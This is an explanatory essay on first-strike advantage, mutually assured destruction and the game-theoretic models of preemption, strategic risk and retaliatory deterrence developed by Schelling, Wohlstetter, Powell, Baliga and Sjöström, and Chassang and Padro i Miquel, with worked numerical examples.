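# First-strike advantage and mutually assured destruction: how they change the incentives to deceive and to cooperate

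## What striking first, striking back and mutual destruction mean

A first-strike advantage is what a side gains by attacking before its rival does, compared with being attacked first or attacking at the same time. Mutually assured destruction, or MAD, means that each side could absorb the other's attack and still destroy the attacker, so starting a war would be suicidal. American strategists worked out both ideas for nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists and political scientists have since built general models of both and applied them to civil wars as well as to superpowers, and some writers now apply the ideas to states racing to build advanced AI. The two conditions give rivals very different reasons to attack, to keep agreements and to tell the truth about their preparations.

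The usual illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which a householder takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on without end. The danger comes entirely from the fact that whoever shoots first is more likely to live. The same problem can arise between people who aren't enemies. Schelling noted that business partners are in this position when each suspects the other of planning to run off with their joint assets.

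### The four outcomes

To make the example exact, give each side two choices, attack or wait, and put a number (a payoff) on how good each result is for it. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, set the problem up with these four outcomes, seen here from one player's side:

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Player waits** | Peace (P) | Player suffers the first strike (S) |
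| **Player attacks** | Player strikes first (F) | Both strike (W) |

They assume that surprising the rival (F) is better than a simultaneous clash (W), which is better than taking the first blow (S). This ordering, F > W > S, is the first-strike advantage. It doesn't specify how any of the three outcomes compares with peace, so it holds even for a householder who would hate to shoot anybody.

The analysis below relies mostly on two differences between payoffs. The *predatory incentive*, F − P, is what a player gains by attacking a rival who would have stayed peaceful. The *preemptive incentive*, W − S, is what a player gains by attacking, rather than waiting, when the rival is going to attack. The householder's predatory incentive is negative and his preemptive incentive is positive, so he gains from attacking only if his rival is going to attack.

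Peace is worth more the longer it lasts. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, each peaceful period yields a benefit π, and each side values the next period's benefit at a fraction δ of this period's, so permanent peace is worth π/(1 − δ). If π is 1 and δ is 0.9, peace is worth 10. If δ falls to two thirds because a government doubts it will survive, the same peace is worth 3.

### One table, several games

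An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. It need not be good for either side. Different payoffs in the same table produce different equilibria, and game theorists have named the best-known cases. The numbers below are illustrative, and those in the stag hunt row are from Schelling's example, multiplied by ten.

| Situation | P | F | W | S | Equilibria |
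|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 | Both wait, or both attack |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | −5 | Both attack |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | −50 | −5 | One attacks, the other waits |
| MAD | 3 | −50 | −50 | −50 | Both wait (both attacking survives only as a tie) |

The burglar's game is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can bring down a stag together but may each desert to catch a rabbit alone. Peace is the best outcome for both sides, so both wait if each expects the other to wait. If each expects an attack, both attack, because attacking then yields 0 and waiting yields −5.

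If the value of peace falls from 10 to 3, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story in which police question two prisoners separately and each does better by accusing the other. If its rival waits, a player gets 5 by attacking and 3 by waiting. If its rival attacks, it gets 0 by attacking and −5 by waiting. Attacking is better whatever the rival does, so both players attack and get 0, when they could have had 3 by waiting. Fear is no longer needed to explain the war, because each player would attack even if it knew its rival would wait.

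Baliga and Sjöström's survey *Causes of War* (2024) derives these payoffs from the first-strike advantage, θ, and the cost of war to each side, φ. Two sides each hold half of a territory worth 1, and a side that attacks first wins all of it with probability ½ + θ. Without risk aversion and a further private cost of attacking, both of which the survey includes, the predatory incentive is θ − φ and the preemptive incentive is θ. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the first-strike advantage exceeds the cost of war, and a stag hunt when the cost is larger. The cost of war does not affect the preemptive incentive, because a side that expects an attack will bear that cost whether or not it waits. Raising the cost equally for both sides can therefore remove the incentive to attack a peaceful neighbour, but it does not reduce the incentive to strike before an aggressive one does.

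In *chicken*, two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A clash is so bad for both that W drops below S, which breaks the ordering F > W > S. For that to happen, a player who holds back must be able to escape the war by giving in. A country whose missile fields have just been destroyed can't do that, so chicken is a poor description of a surprise attack. It fits better where the aggressive move is a challenge, such as sending troops into disputed land and making it too humiliating to pull them out. In Baliga and Sjöström's version, each side's attempt to commit itself succeeds with probability q, and if both sides try, war follows with probability q², the chance that both succeed. They cite the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France built forts to stake claims, local commanders clashed, and neither government found it possible to back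 down from a war it had not wanted.

### When aggression breeds aggression

Stag hunt and chicken differ in how a player should respond to a rival who is more likely to attack. Suppose the rival attacks with probability *p*. Attacking is the better choice only when *p* is above one half with the stag hunt numbers, and only when *p* is below about 4 per cent with the chicken numbers. Economists call actions *strategic complements* when one side's aggression makes aggression more attractive to the other, and *strategic substitutes* when it makes aggression less attractive. In the table's terms, actions are complements if W − S is greater than F − P, and substitutes if it is smaller.

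Much of the disagreement between hawks and doves depends on this comparison. Baliga and Sjöström write that a show of toughness in a stag hunt can set off a war, because fear drives the fighting, while in chicken it can make the opponent back down, because aggression there comes from a lack of fear. The same arms purchase or troop movement can therefore be reckless in one setting and prudent in the other. Their earlier paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2020), finds that actions are complements, as in a stag hunt, when the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large, and substitutes, as in chicken, otherwise. That result comes from a bargaining game in which the side in the weaker position can concede. If the only choice is whether to attack, and any attack means war, actions are complements however large the losses from war.

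### Preemptive and preventive attack

In the strict sense, a *preemptive attack* is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to attack, and a *preventive attack* is one it makes to stop the other side from becoming stronger later. Politicians use "preemptive" more loosely. *Striking First* (2006), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, describes preemption as wanting to strike first rather than second, and prevention as wanting to fight sooner rather than later. Its model case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Its examples of prevention are Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to the study, true preemption is rare, partly because the political damage from striking first can outweigh the military advantage. Israel considered striking Egypt first in October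 1973 but held back for that reason.

Preemption depends on the preemptive incentive, so a state gains nothing by striking first if W is no better than S. Prevention, however, can happen without any first-strike advantage. It requires an expected shift in power and a *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer a deal to fighting but at least one cannot make a believable promise to keep it. A rising state may sincerely promise to behave well in ten years' time, but its neighbour may still doubt that it will keep the promise once the neighbour is too weak to resist.

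Governments have a motive to call their strikes pre-emptive rather than preventive, because international law has traditionally tolerated force against an imminent attack but not against a distant threat. When American and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader in 2026, officials of both countries called the operation pre-emptive. Legal scholars quoted in the *Mail & Guardian*'s *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026) replied that dangerous capabilities are not the same as an imminent attack, and the newspaper noted that no detailed public evidence of imminence had appeared. On that record the strikes look preventive. In an earlier round of the dispute, the strategist Colin Gray argued that the quarrels over "preemption" in American policy were really all about prevention.

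### Large arsenals and arsenals that survive

The MAD row is the only one in the table where F has collapsed along with W and S. Terrible weapons alone do not produce this result. Schelling compared them to the revolver in the Old West, which enabled either man to kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so gunfighters had every reason to draw first. If each could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, he would have little reason to draw first. Schelling concluded that a balance of terror is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

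That power is a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing the other side's attack. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) called it "assured destruction" and made it the cornerstone of American policy. He also warned that "first-strike capability" is ambiguous. It can mean simply the ability to fire first, which any nuclear power has, but strategists normally use it to mean the ability to eliminate the victim's retaliatory forces by doing so. According to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*'s *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), Donald Brennan, a critic of the policy, added "mutual" to "assured destruction" in 1969 to create the acronym MAD.

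*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) makes the fullest early case for taking seriously whether weapons would survive an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, was disputing the belief that war between the superpowers had become unthinkable once both had hydrogen bombs. A journalist had written that aggression would be madness even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and America had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that this assumed the ten bombs would be delivered. He calculated that under an attack on that scale, a bomber on the ground would have about one chance in a million of surviving, even in a very strong shelter. Schelling similarly argued that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

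Surviving an attack was only one of six requirements that Wohlstetter set for a retaliatory force. It had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. Weapons that met one requirement well often met another badly. Missile submarines, for example, were hard to find, but they were also hard to reach with an order once the communication centres had been destroyed. Buying more of everything would not solve the problem, because a missile costing perhaps sixteen million dollars could destroy a bomber squadron costing half a billion. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the cost ratio favoured the attacker by at least ten to one.

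Wohlstetter also objected to the idea that the prospect of destruction is enough to deter an attack. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. Its leaders might judge a surprise attack the smaller risk if they faced a disastrous defeat on their borders, revolt in their satellite states, or what they took to be preparations for an American attack. In the table, P can therefore fall as well as F, and deterrence holds only while P is higher.

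When both sides have secure second-strike forces, the incentive to preempt shrinks towards zero, because launching early saves nothing. This is the core of *crisis stability*, the degree to which neither side is pushed to attack first when war already seems likely. The zero in the illustration is an idealisation, because some reason to fire first remains if doing so would spare even a few cities.

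### Where the ideas came from

Most of this vocabulary took shape at or around RAND in the late 1950s. Wohlstetter's group had been studying how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their bases, and in *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy* (1968) he described himself as the inventor of the distinction between first strike and second strike. Schelling, who visited RAND in the summer of 1957, wrote *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) when the remedy for vulnerable bombers, keeping them ready to take off within minutes, had raised the new worry that they might set off on a false alarm. The historian Benjamin Wilson, in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), traces Schelling's idea of stability to the models of national income he had built as a young economist, rather than to game theory, which many accounts credit. Wilson points out that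 in a strict prisoner's dilemma nuclear war would be all but inevitable, which Schelling did not believe. Schelling himself denied that strategic thought owed much to game theory. The payoff tables partly reflect later efforts to formalize these ideas, and Chassang and Padro i Miquel present their own model as a formal version of Schelling's reciprocal fear.

### What remains to be settled

In a stag hunt, two sides that both prefer peace may still fight because neither can be certain what the other will do. Theorists call this doubt *strategic risk*, and the first problem is how much of it is enough for fear alone to cause an attack. The second is how reliable retaliation must be to prevent a war. Retaliation removes the temptation to attack if it is certain and overwhelming, but a real force must clear Wohlstetter's hurdles before it can retaliate. The third and hardest problem is when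 a side benefits from telling the truth, and what would make its rival believe it. Because F is greater than W, even a side that has already decided to attack wants its rival to wait, so it has as much reason as a peaceful side to declare that it means no harm.

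## Formal models of attack out of fear

Schelling built a model to test whether mutual fear could lead the householder and the burglar into a gunfight that neither had a reason to start. A small chance that the burglar wants to shoot might make the householder readier to fire, and the burglar might notice and become readier too, until they shoot. Schelling concluded that this mostly could not happen to two players who calculate correctly. Later theorists reached a different answer by assuming that the players know less about each other.

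### Schelling's all-or-nothing result

Schelling's example gives each player 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. He assumes that if both players can see that waiting is the best outcome for both, they choose to wait. He also assumes that a player who has chosen to wait may still attack by error, with a probability *e* that both players know. An attack counts as an error if the player is irrational, secretly prefers war, or launches by accident.

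Suppose *e* is 0.2 for each player and both choose to wait. The chance that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A player is as likely to gain 0.5 from its own error as to lose 0.5 from its rival's, so these cases cancel out, and a joint attack is worth nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.64. A deliberate attack would catch the rival waiting 80 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.4. Waiting is worth less than it was without errors, but it is still better than attacking if the rival also chooses to wait.

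If *e* rises to 0.8 for each player, then against a rival who has chosen to wait, waiting is worth only 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, while attacking is worth 0.1. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players attack and get 0, although each would have got 0.04 if both had waited. Both also attack if only one of them has an *e* of 0.8, because the other attacks in self-defence and the unreliable one, foreseeing this, attacks too.

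Let *h* be the value of a successful surprise attack and −*h* the value of suffering one. Suppose the rival has chosen to wait but may attack by mistake with probability *e*. A player who waits gets 1 with probability 1 − *e* and −*h* with probability *e*. A player who attacks gets *h* with probability 1 − *e* and 0 otherwise. Waiting is better when (1 − *e*) − *eh* > (1 − *e*)*h*, which simplifies to *e* < 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, waiting is better as long as the chance of error is below one half. If *h* is 0.9, so that a successful surprise is almost as good as peace, the chance of error must be below one in ten.

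A higher chance of error makes peace worth less, but neither player has a reason to attack until that chance passes the limit, at which point both attack for certain. Schelling plotted a case in which one player's chance of error stays at 0.2 while the other's rises. Peace is still worth about 0.25 to the first player and 0.55 to the second just before the second player's chance reaches one half, and both get 0 just after. Both players can see whether the basic chance of error is enough to make somebody attack, so in this model the further layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing, and fear does not turn a small danger into a larger one.

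Schelling obtained the same result when he let the players move in turn, with a new chance of error at every turn. These chances accumulate, so at 5 per cent a turn, a rival with fourteen turns to come is more likely than not to attack by error at some point. If *h* is 0.5, that risk makes whoever moves first attack at once. With ten turns to come, nobody chooses to attack. A low risk of error per turn can therefore destroy peace if a confrontation lasts long enough, but the collapse is still sudden.

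The model also has the odd implication for weapons policy that a player can gain by making itself worse at surprise attack. Suppose one player's chance of error is 0.2 and its rival's is 0.6. The more reliable player gets 0.12 from waiting and 0.2 from attacking, so it attacks. The rival foresees this and attacks too, and both end with 0. Now suppose the reliable player visibly loses its ability to achieve surprise, so that attacking is worth nothing to it. Waiting is now worth 0.08 to that player, so it waits, and both do better than before. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on the vault that holds their money. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

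### Nervousness and false alarms

Schelling did find conditions under which fear grows by degrees. If the householder shoots out of nervousness rather than calculation, and he and the burglar make each other more nervous, a shot becomes steadily more likely. Schelling was not satisfied with this because it explains the spiral by physiology. A group that votes on whether to attack can behave similarly even if every member is rational. Its members have different thresholds for attacking, and the result depends partly on who is absent, so a greater danger from outside makes a majority for war more likely but not certain.

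His third case is closer to the military problem. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely. A government that becomes more afraid of surprise will rationally accept weaker evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival is then in greater danger and accepts weaker evidence too. Depending on the numbers, these adjustments either settle at a higher level of risk or keep raising the risk without settling.

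In this version, war can start even if neither government prefers it. As long as each finds it best to accept some chance of missing a real attack in order to limit false alarms, both still prefer joint restraint to a deliberate strike. The extra danger comes from launches that neither would have ordered with better information. This is a more plausible route from fear to war than the endless regress of suspicions, and it depends as much on the quality of radar and the time available to decide as on either government's intentions.

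### Powell's objection

Cold War strategists often argued that first-strike advantages remained dangerous even under mutually assured destruction. A state that expects terrible retaliation whatever it does may still launch if it thinks war is almost certain, because going first seems the least bad option. Robert Powell's *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) argues that this reasoning puts too much weight on the first-strike advantage. It identifies general conditions under which a crisis is completely stable, meaning that the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero, even though both sides would gain from going first if war came. The first-strike advantage is one of several factors that determine whether a crisis is stable.

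Schelling's game of alternate turns shows how an advantage in striking first can coexist with complete safety. If there is no chance of error, the player with the last move will not attack, because it prefers peace. The player who moves just before knows this, so it has no attack to preempt and, also preferring peace, does not attack either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the first. Striking first would still bring an advantage, but no player has a reason to expect the attack that would make it worth doing.

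In *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009), a book chapter first printed in 1990, Powell then relaxed the assumption that there are only two nuclear superpowers. Whether a crisis is stable depends on how likely war must look before a first strike is justified. With M powers, the crisis is completely stable if that threshold is above (M − 1)/M, which is one half for two powers, two thirds for three, and eight ninths for nine. A rough intuition is that somebody has to start any war. If the chances of being the one to start it add up to 1 across M powers, at least one power has a chance of 1/M or more. That power can put the chance of the others starting it at no more than (M − 1)/M, so it won't strike if it needs a greater danger than that to justify a strike.

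Under this result, stability is harder to guarantee when there are more powers. If every power would strike once it thought war 70 per cent likely, stability is guaranteed among three powers but not among four. Four such powers may still be stable, because the condition is sufficient for stability but may not be necessary.

Powell's argument refutes the claim that a first-strike advantage is enough to make a crisis unstable. It leaves open how far real crises meet his conditions, and uncertainty about the opponent could bring the instability back. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, modelled rivals who have an incentive to strike first and incomplete information about each other. He wanted to explain why the superpowers aimed missiles at each other's weapons when neither could expect to disarm the other. In his models, this strategy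 serves to convince the adversary that there is some chance of a first strike as a last resort, and it need not be irrational. A state may therefore want its opponent to be a little afraid of a first strike, which is dangerous if fear can spread from one side to the other.

### The Hobbesian trap

Baliga and Sjöström's survey shows how fear of attack can spread. Each player has a cost of attacking that its rival can't observe, such as a leader's distaste for aggression. Players with very low costs will attack regardless of what they expect the rival to do. Most players are *security-seekers*, who would leave a peaceful neighbour alone but would rather strike first than be struck. The survey calls this spread of fear the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that even if the wicked were few, people who can't tell them from the righteous must suspect everybody.

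In an invented example, two players each hold half of a territory worth 100, war costs each of them 20, and striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. Before the private cost, the predatory incentive is 30 − 20 = 10 and the preemptive incentive is 30. A player that thinks its rival will attack with probability *q* therefore attacks if its private cost is below 10 + 20*q*.

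Now suppose private costs are spread evenly between 9 and 29.5. About 5 per cent of players have costs below 10 and attack regardless, though even they gain at most 1 point out of 100. That 5 per cent risk of attack raises the cut-off from 10 to almost 11, and nearly 10 per cent of players have costs below that. Once the others expect those players to attack too, the cut-off rises again, and 14 per cent of players fall below it. After 29 rounds of this reasoning, every possible player attacks and war is certain, although all of them would have preferred peace to the war they get.

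This result is fragile because the survey's conditions for certain war exclude anyone who would refuse to attack even when sure of being attacked. In the example, that means anyone with a private cost above 30. The next table changes only the highest private cost.

| Range of private costs | Players who attack regardless | Players who never attack | Share who attack in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
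| 9 to 60 | 2% | 59% | 3% |
| 9 to 40 | 3% | 32% | 9% |
| 9 to 31 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 9 to 29.5 | 5% | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, fear raises the share of attackers only from about 2 to about 3 per cent. In the third row it multiplies the share by eleven, and in the fourth everyone attacks. So fear can multiply gradually among rational players after all, provided that they differ from one another and can't see the differences. Schelling's sudden collapse reappears only when hardly anyone is certain to stay peaceful.

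In the upper rows, a second spiral restrains the players. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) describes it alongside the first. If a rival may be someone who never attacks, a player who is almost that peaceful is willing to wait, which reassures somebody slightly less peaceful, and so on. The outcome depends on where the two spirals meet. Much of the public argument about dangerous rivals is about how many fanatics the other side has. In this model, the number of people who would hold back even under threat can matter as much, and it is probably harder to observe.

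The same paper considers players whose motives are related, for instance because both want the same oil field and each has some idea of its value. A player who finds the field tempting then suspects that its rival does too, which strengthens the fear of facing a determined attacker. But if the motives are very closely related, each player can infer the other's from its own. Most of the uncertainty then disappears, and the game may again have both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium, so the effect of a shared prize on the spiral is ambiguous.

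The cascade may not describe real disputes well. It takes 29 rounds of reasoning, which is a lot to expect of anybody, and if players stopped after three, only 14 per cent would attack. Talk can sometimes interrupt the process even when it is not binding and has no direct effect on payoffs. The political scientist James Fearon has also doubted that stag-hunt fear explains many actual wars. Still, the model shows that a war is not evidence of aggressive motives on either side, since 95 per cent of the attackers in the last row are security-seekers.

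### How slight uncertainty can defeat peace

The Hobbesian trap requires a population with widely different motives. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, fear matters even though both sides place the same value on peace and know that value almost exactly.

They start with two sides that know everything about the game. Let V be the value of lasting peace, π/(1 − δ) in the earlier notation. Attack by both sides is always an equilibrium, because W is greater than S. Peace is also an equilibrium if V is at least F, because then neither side gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour. W and S don't affect this second condition, because they matter only if the rival attacks, and in a peaceful equilibrium each side is sure that its rival won't.

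Now suppose that the benefit of peace varies a little from period to period, and that each side sees only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. In the most peaceful equilibrium of this game, each side waits if its estimate is above some cut-off and attacks if it is below. Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove that as the inaccuracies shrink towards nothing, two equally armed sides can keep the peace only if

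V − F > W − S.

For peace to hold under strategic risk, a side must lose more by attacking a peaceful rival than it gains by preempting an aggressive one. The preemptive incentive therefore matters just as much as the predatory incentive to attack a peaceful rival, which is the only one that matters under common knowledge.

Errors too small to notice can have so large an effect because of the position of a side whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off. Its rival's estimate is about as likely to be just below the cut-off as just above it, so this side must assume a roughly even chance of attack, however precise the estimates are. At even odds, waiting is worth the average of V and S, and attacking is worth the average of F and W. If attacking is worth more, the side on the cut-off attacks, and so do sides with slightly higher estimates. This raises the cut-off, and the same argument applies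 to a side at the new cut-off. The cut-off stops rising only when peace is valuable enough that waiting is worth as much as attacking at even odds.

The sides are rarely at the cut-off between attacking and waiting, and the chance that one attacks while the other waits becomes very small. Fear does its harm earlier, by determining which of the two equilibria the sides can reach. In such a war, both sides would attack at the same moment, and misunderstanding would not be the cause.

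In Schelling's own example, V − F and W − S are both 0.5, which is exactly on the boundary. If surprise were worth any more, peace would fail under strategic risk even if nobody ever attacked by error. Schelling avoided this result by assuming that two players who both see peace as the best outcome will choose it. He conceded in passing that this assumption is doubtful when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise.

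V − F is greater than W − S exactly when a side needs to think an attack more than 50 per cent likely before it prefers to strike. This threshold matches (M − 1)/M in Powell's model, which is one half for two powers. The two models are built differently, so the comparison is limited, but in both of them peace is safe if each side would rather wait when the odds are even.

Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty is more realistic. In their 2009 paper, Baliga and Sjöström object that models of vanishing noise leave each player very sure of its opponent's true payoffs, which they consider implausible for many conflicts. The objection is reasonable when a government is trying to guess what a secretive rival wants. But these models are still useful because they suggest that better intelligence about a rival's interests will not by itself remove the danger. Even with nearly perfect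 knowledge of the payoffs, each side remains unsure what the other will do.

### Light, medium and very destructive arsenals

Chassang and Padro i Miquel wanted to explain why two kinds of weapon seem to have had opposite effects. Many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing a direct war between the superpowers, and many blame the spread of semi-automatic rifles for fuelling civil wars in Africa. If weapons deter by making war more destructive, both should have made war less likely.

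The next table gives three pairs of equally armed rivals, with peace always worth 10. The figures are illustrative.

| Arsenals | F | W | S | V − F | W − S | Peace under common knowledge? | Peace under strategic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 7 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Very destructive | −20 | −21 | −22 | 30 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

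Each increase in weapons makes war worse for everyone, so F falls from row to row. It also weakens the temptation to attack a peaceful neighbour, which by itself would make peace safer. But from the first row to the second, the payoff for the victim of a surprise attack falls by 4, while the attacker's falls by only 1. The preemptive incentive grows from 1.5 to 4 and exceeds the loss from breaking the peace, so the rivals fight. In the third row, war ruins everyone, whoever starts it. Going first saves only 1 point out of more than 20, and attacking a peaceful rival loses 30.

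Their benchmark model shows how the medium case arises. Each side wins a share of a prize in proportion to its weapons and suffers damage that depends on the weapons used against it. Surprise makes the attacker's weapons more effective and the victim's less effective. As more weapons are used, damage may rise slowly at first, then steeply, and then level off because little is left to destroy. In that case, a modest addition to both arsenals can push the victim of a surprise attack onto the steep part of the curve while the attacker is still on the gentle part. Chassang and Padro i Miquel illustrate the steep part with the arrival of machine guns in a society that had fought with traditional weapons. On the final, level part, further weapons change very little for either side.

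The reassuring result in the third row depends on an assumption that Wohlstetter would have questioned. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suppose that as arsenals become very large, the difference between suffering a surprise attack and fighting a simultaneous war shrinks to its minimum. This is reasonable if the victim's weapons survive and can retaliate. If a surprise attack could destroy them on the ground, F might stay at 8 while W fell to −21 and S to −40, which would make the most destructive arsenals the most dangerous.

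### Peacekeepers and unequal rivals

The distinction between temptation and fear also changes the case for outside intervention. Suppose peacekeepers promise to end any war, but only after a delay. Under common knowledge, this promise makes peace harder to keep than a promise never to intervene, because the attacker still gains from surprise early on and the peacekeepers spare it the long, damaging war that would have followed.

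Under strategic risk, the promise also helps the victim, who has less to fear from waiting. If the expected intervention raises F from 7 to 7.5, W from 2 to 3, and S from −2 to 1 in the example of medium arsenals, attacking a peaceful neighbour becomes slightly more attractive. But V − F is now 2.5 and W − S is only 2, so peace becomes possible where it wasn't before. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that late intervention helps most when the victim of a first strike falls further behind as the war goes on. Where victims can recover and hit back, they close the gap without outside help, and an intervention that comes too late weakens the deterrent while doing little to reduce the fear.

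Unequal strength works in a similar way. Under common knowledge, it can only endanger peace, because it makes attack more profitable for the stronger side. Under strategic risk, each side's fear adds to the other's, and peace requires that V exceed F for each side and that the product of the two sides' V − F exceed the product of their W − S. The equal rivals with medium arsenals fail this test, since 3 × 3 is less than 4 × 4.

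If one side becomes far stronger, it expects to win whether or not it strikes first, so its F, W and S might be 9, 8.5 and 8. The weaker side expects to lose in any case, and its values might be −4, −5.5 and −6. Each side gains only 0.5 by preempting. The product of the losses from breaking the peace is 1 × 14 = 14, far more than the product of the preemptive incentives, 0.25, so peace is secure. Two sides that would have fought if they were equally strong can stay at peace when one is much stronger, because the order of attack then makes little difference to either. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that arming the weaker side to match the stronger may be a mistake.

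They don't conclude that the weaker side should disarm, because its weapons also help to deter an attack. In the example, the stronger side would get 10 from peace and 9 from a surprise attack. Suppose that this 9 consists of spoils worth 12, less 3 for damage from the victim's surviving weapons. If those weapons could do only 1 of damage, the attack would be worth 11, and the stronger side would attack even a neighbour it had no reason to fear. Defensive weapons can have the same effect even if the weaker side keeps its whole arsenal, because they limit the victim's ability to retaliate, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out in a separate paper.

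## Formal models of deterrence by retaliation

In the models above, an attacker knows the outcome of a successful surprise attack. A nuclear attacker can't know this, because the outcome depends on whether enough of the victim's weapons survive to retaliate. A model of deterrence therefore has to include how confident the attacker is that too few will survive.

### How sure an attacker must be

Let V be the value of lasting peace, as before, and let F be the value of a first strike that goes unanswered. If the victim retaliates, the attacker loses L. An attacker that expects to disarm its victim with probability *q* gets, on average, *q*F − (1 − *q*)L. It attacks only if this is more than V, which means

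*q* > (V + L)/(F + L).

Suppose peace is worth 10 to the attacker and an unanswered strike 12. If the victim could never retaliate, the attacker would strike for the extra 2. If retaliation would reduce the attacker's payoff to −1,000, the attacker would strike only if it were more than 99.8 per cent sure of disarming the victim. Raising the value of an unanswered strike to 50 lowers that threshold only to 96 per cent. If the payoff after retaliation were −10 instead, with an unanswered strike still worth 50, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

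*MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations in different star systems, gives four conditions for an attacker to escape punishment. The attacker must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the ability of the victim and its allies to retaliate, and face no third party that is willing and able to step in. If it is 95 per cent sure of each condition, it is only 81 per cent sure of all four. To be 99.8 per cent sure overall, which few military plans allow, it must be about 99.95 per cent sure of each.

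The third party is the hardest part to estimate, because the attacker may not know that it exists. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) studied an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and has found a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it. In his example, striking is clearly better if nobody else is involved. Over a short horizon, striking is still better whatever else the agent believes, as long as the agent puts the chance that some unseen party will act at 44.5 per cent or less. Over two hundred periods, that limit falls to 3.9 per cent. Above the limit, striking may still be right, but that depends on the agent's guesses about what unseen parties would do.

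### Why a crisis weakens deterrence

The 99.8 per cent figure assumes that a state that waits will not be attacked. If the state instead expects its rival to attack with probability 0.1, and being attacked also costs 1,000, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −91, and the confidence needed for a first strike falls to about 90 per cent. If the expected probability of attack is 0.5, the confidence needed falls to about 50 per cent. An expected risk *r* of being attacked multiplies the threshold by 1 − *r*. When L is far larger than V and F, a state does best to attack once the risk of disaster from waiting exceeds the risk of disaster from striking.

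In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used the same comparison to ask how likely an American attack would have to look before Soviet leaders preferred to strike. He called this probability the "critical risk". With the payoffs above, a Soviet Union that was 90 per cent sure of disarming the United States would have a critical risk of about 10 per cent. If it were only 5 per cent sure, its critical risk would be about 95 per cent.

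American weapons that can survive an attack threaten punishment, and they also let Soviet leaders wait out a crisis without concluding that they must attack. Ellsberg concluded that a proposal to put unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe could make a Soviet attack more likely, even though it added to the American arsenal. A well-planned Soviet surprise attack could destroy the missiles on the ground, so they would have added little to Soviet losses in that case. But they would have done great damage if the United States fired first. The Soviet Union would therefore have had more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an American strike.

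### Counting the survivors

Suppose an attacker fires two missiles at each of a victim's 100 missile launchers, and each shot has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. A launcher survives both shots with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so about 4 launchers survive. If the victim has 1,000 launchers and the attacker again fires two missiles at each, the same percentage survives, but that is now about 40 launchers, so the victim can retaliate with ten times as many.

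If a single surviving launcher could inflict the full loss L, the attacker would have to destroy every one. To be 99.8 per cent sure of that, it would need seven shots at each of the 100 launchers, or 700 missiles. If a crisis lowered the attacker's threshold to 90 per cent, 500 missiles would be enough. Against 1,000 launchers, the attacker would need 9,000 missiles to be 99.8 per cent sure.

Schelling used similar arithmetic to argue that deep cuts in missile numbers could make a surprise attack easier. He supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, or twice as many, and if it starts with 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400, or three times as many.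 Cheating on an arms agreement is therefore more dangerous when the permitted numbers are low, because a small hidden stock might be enough for a disarming strike.

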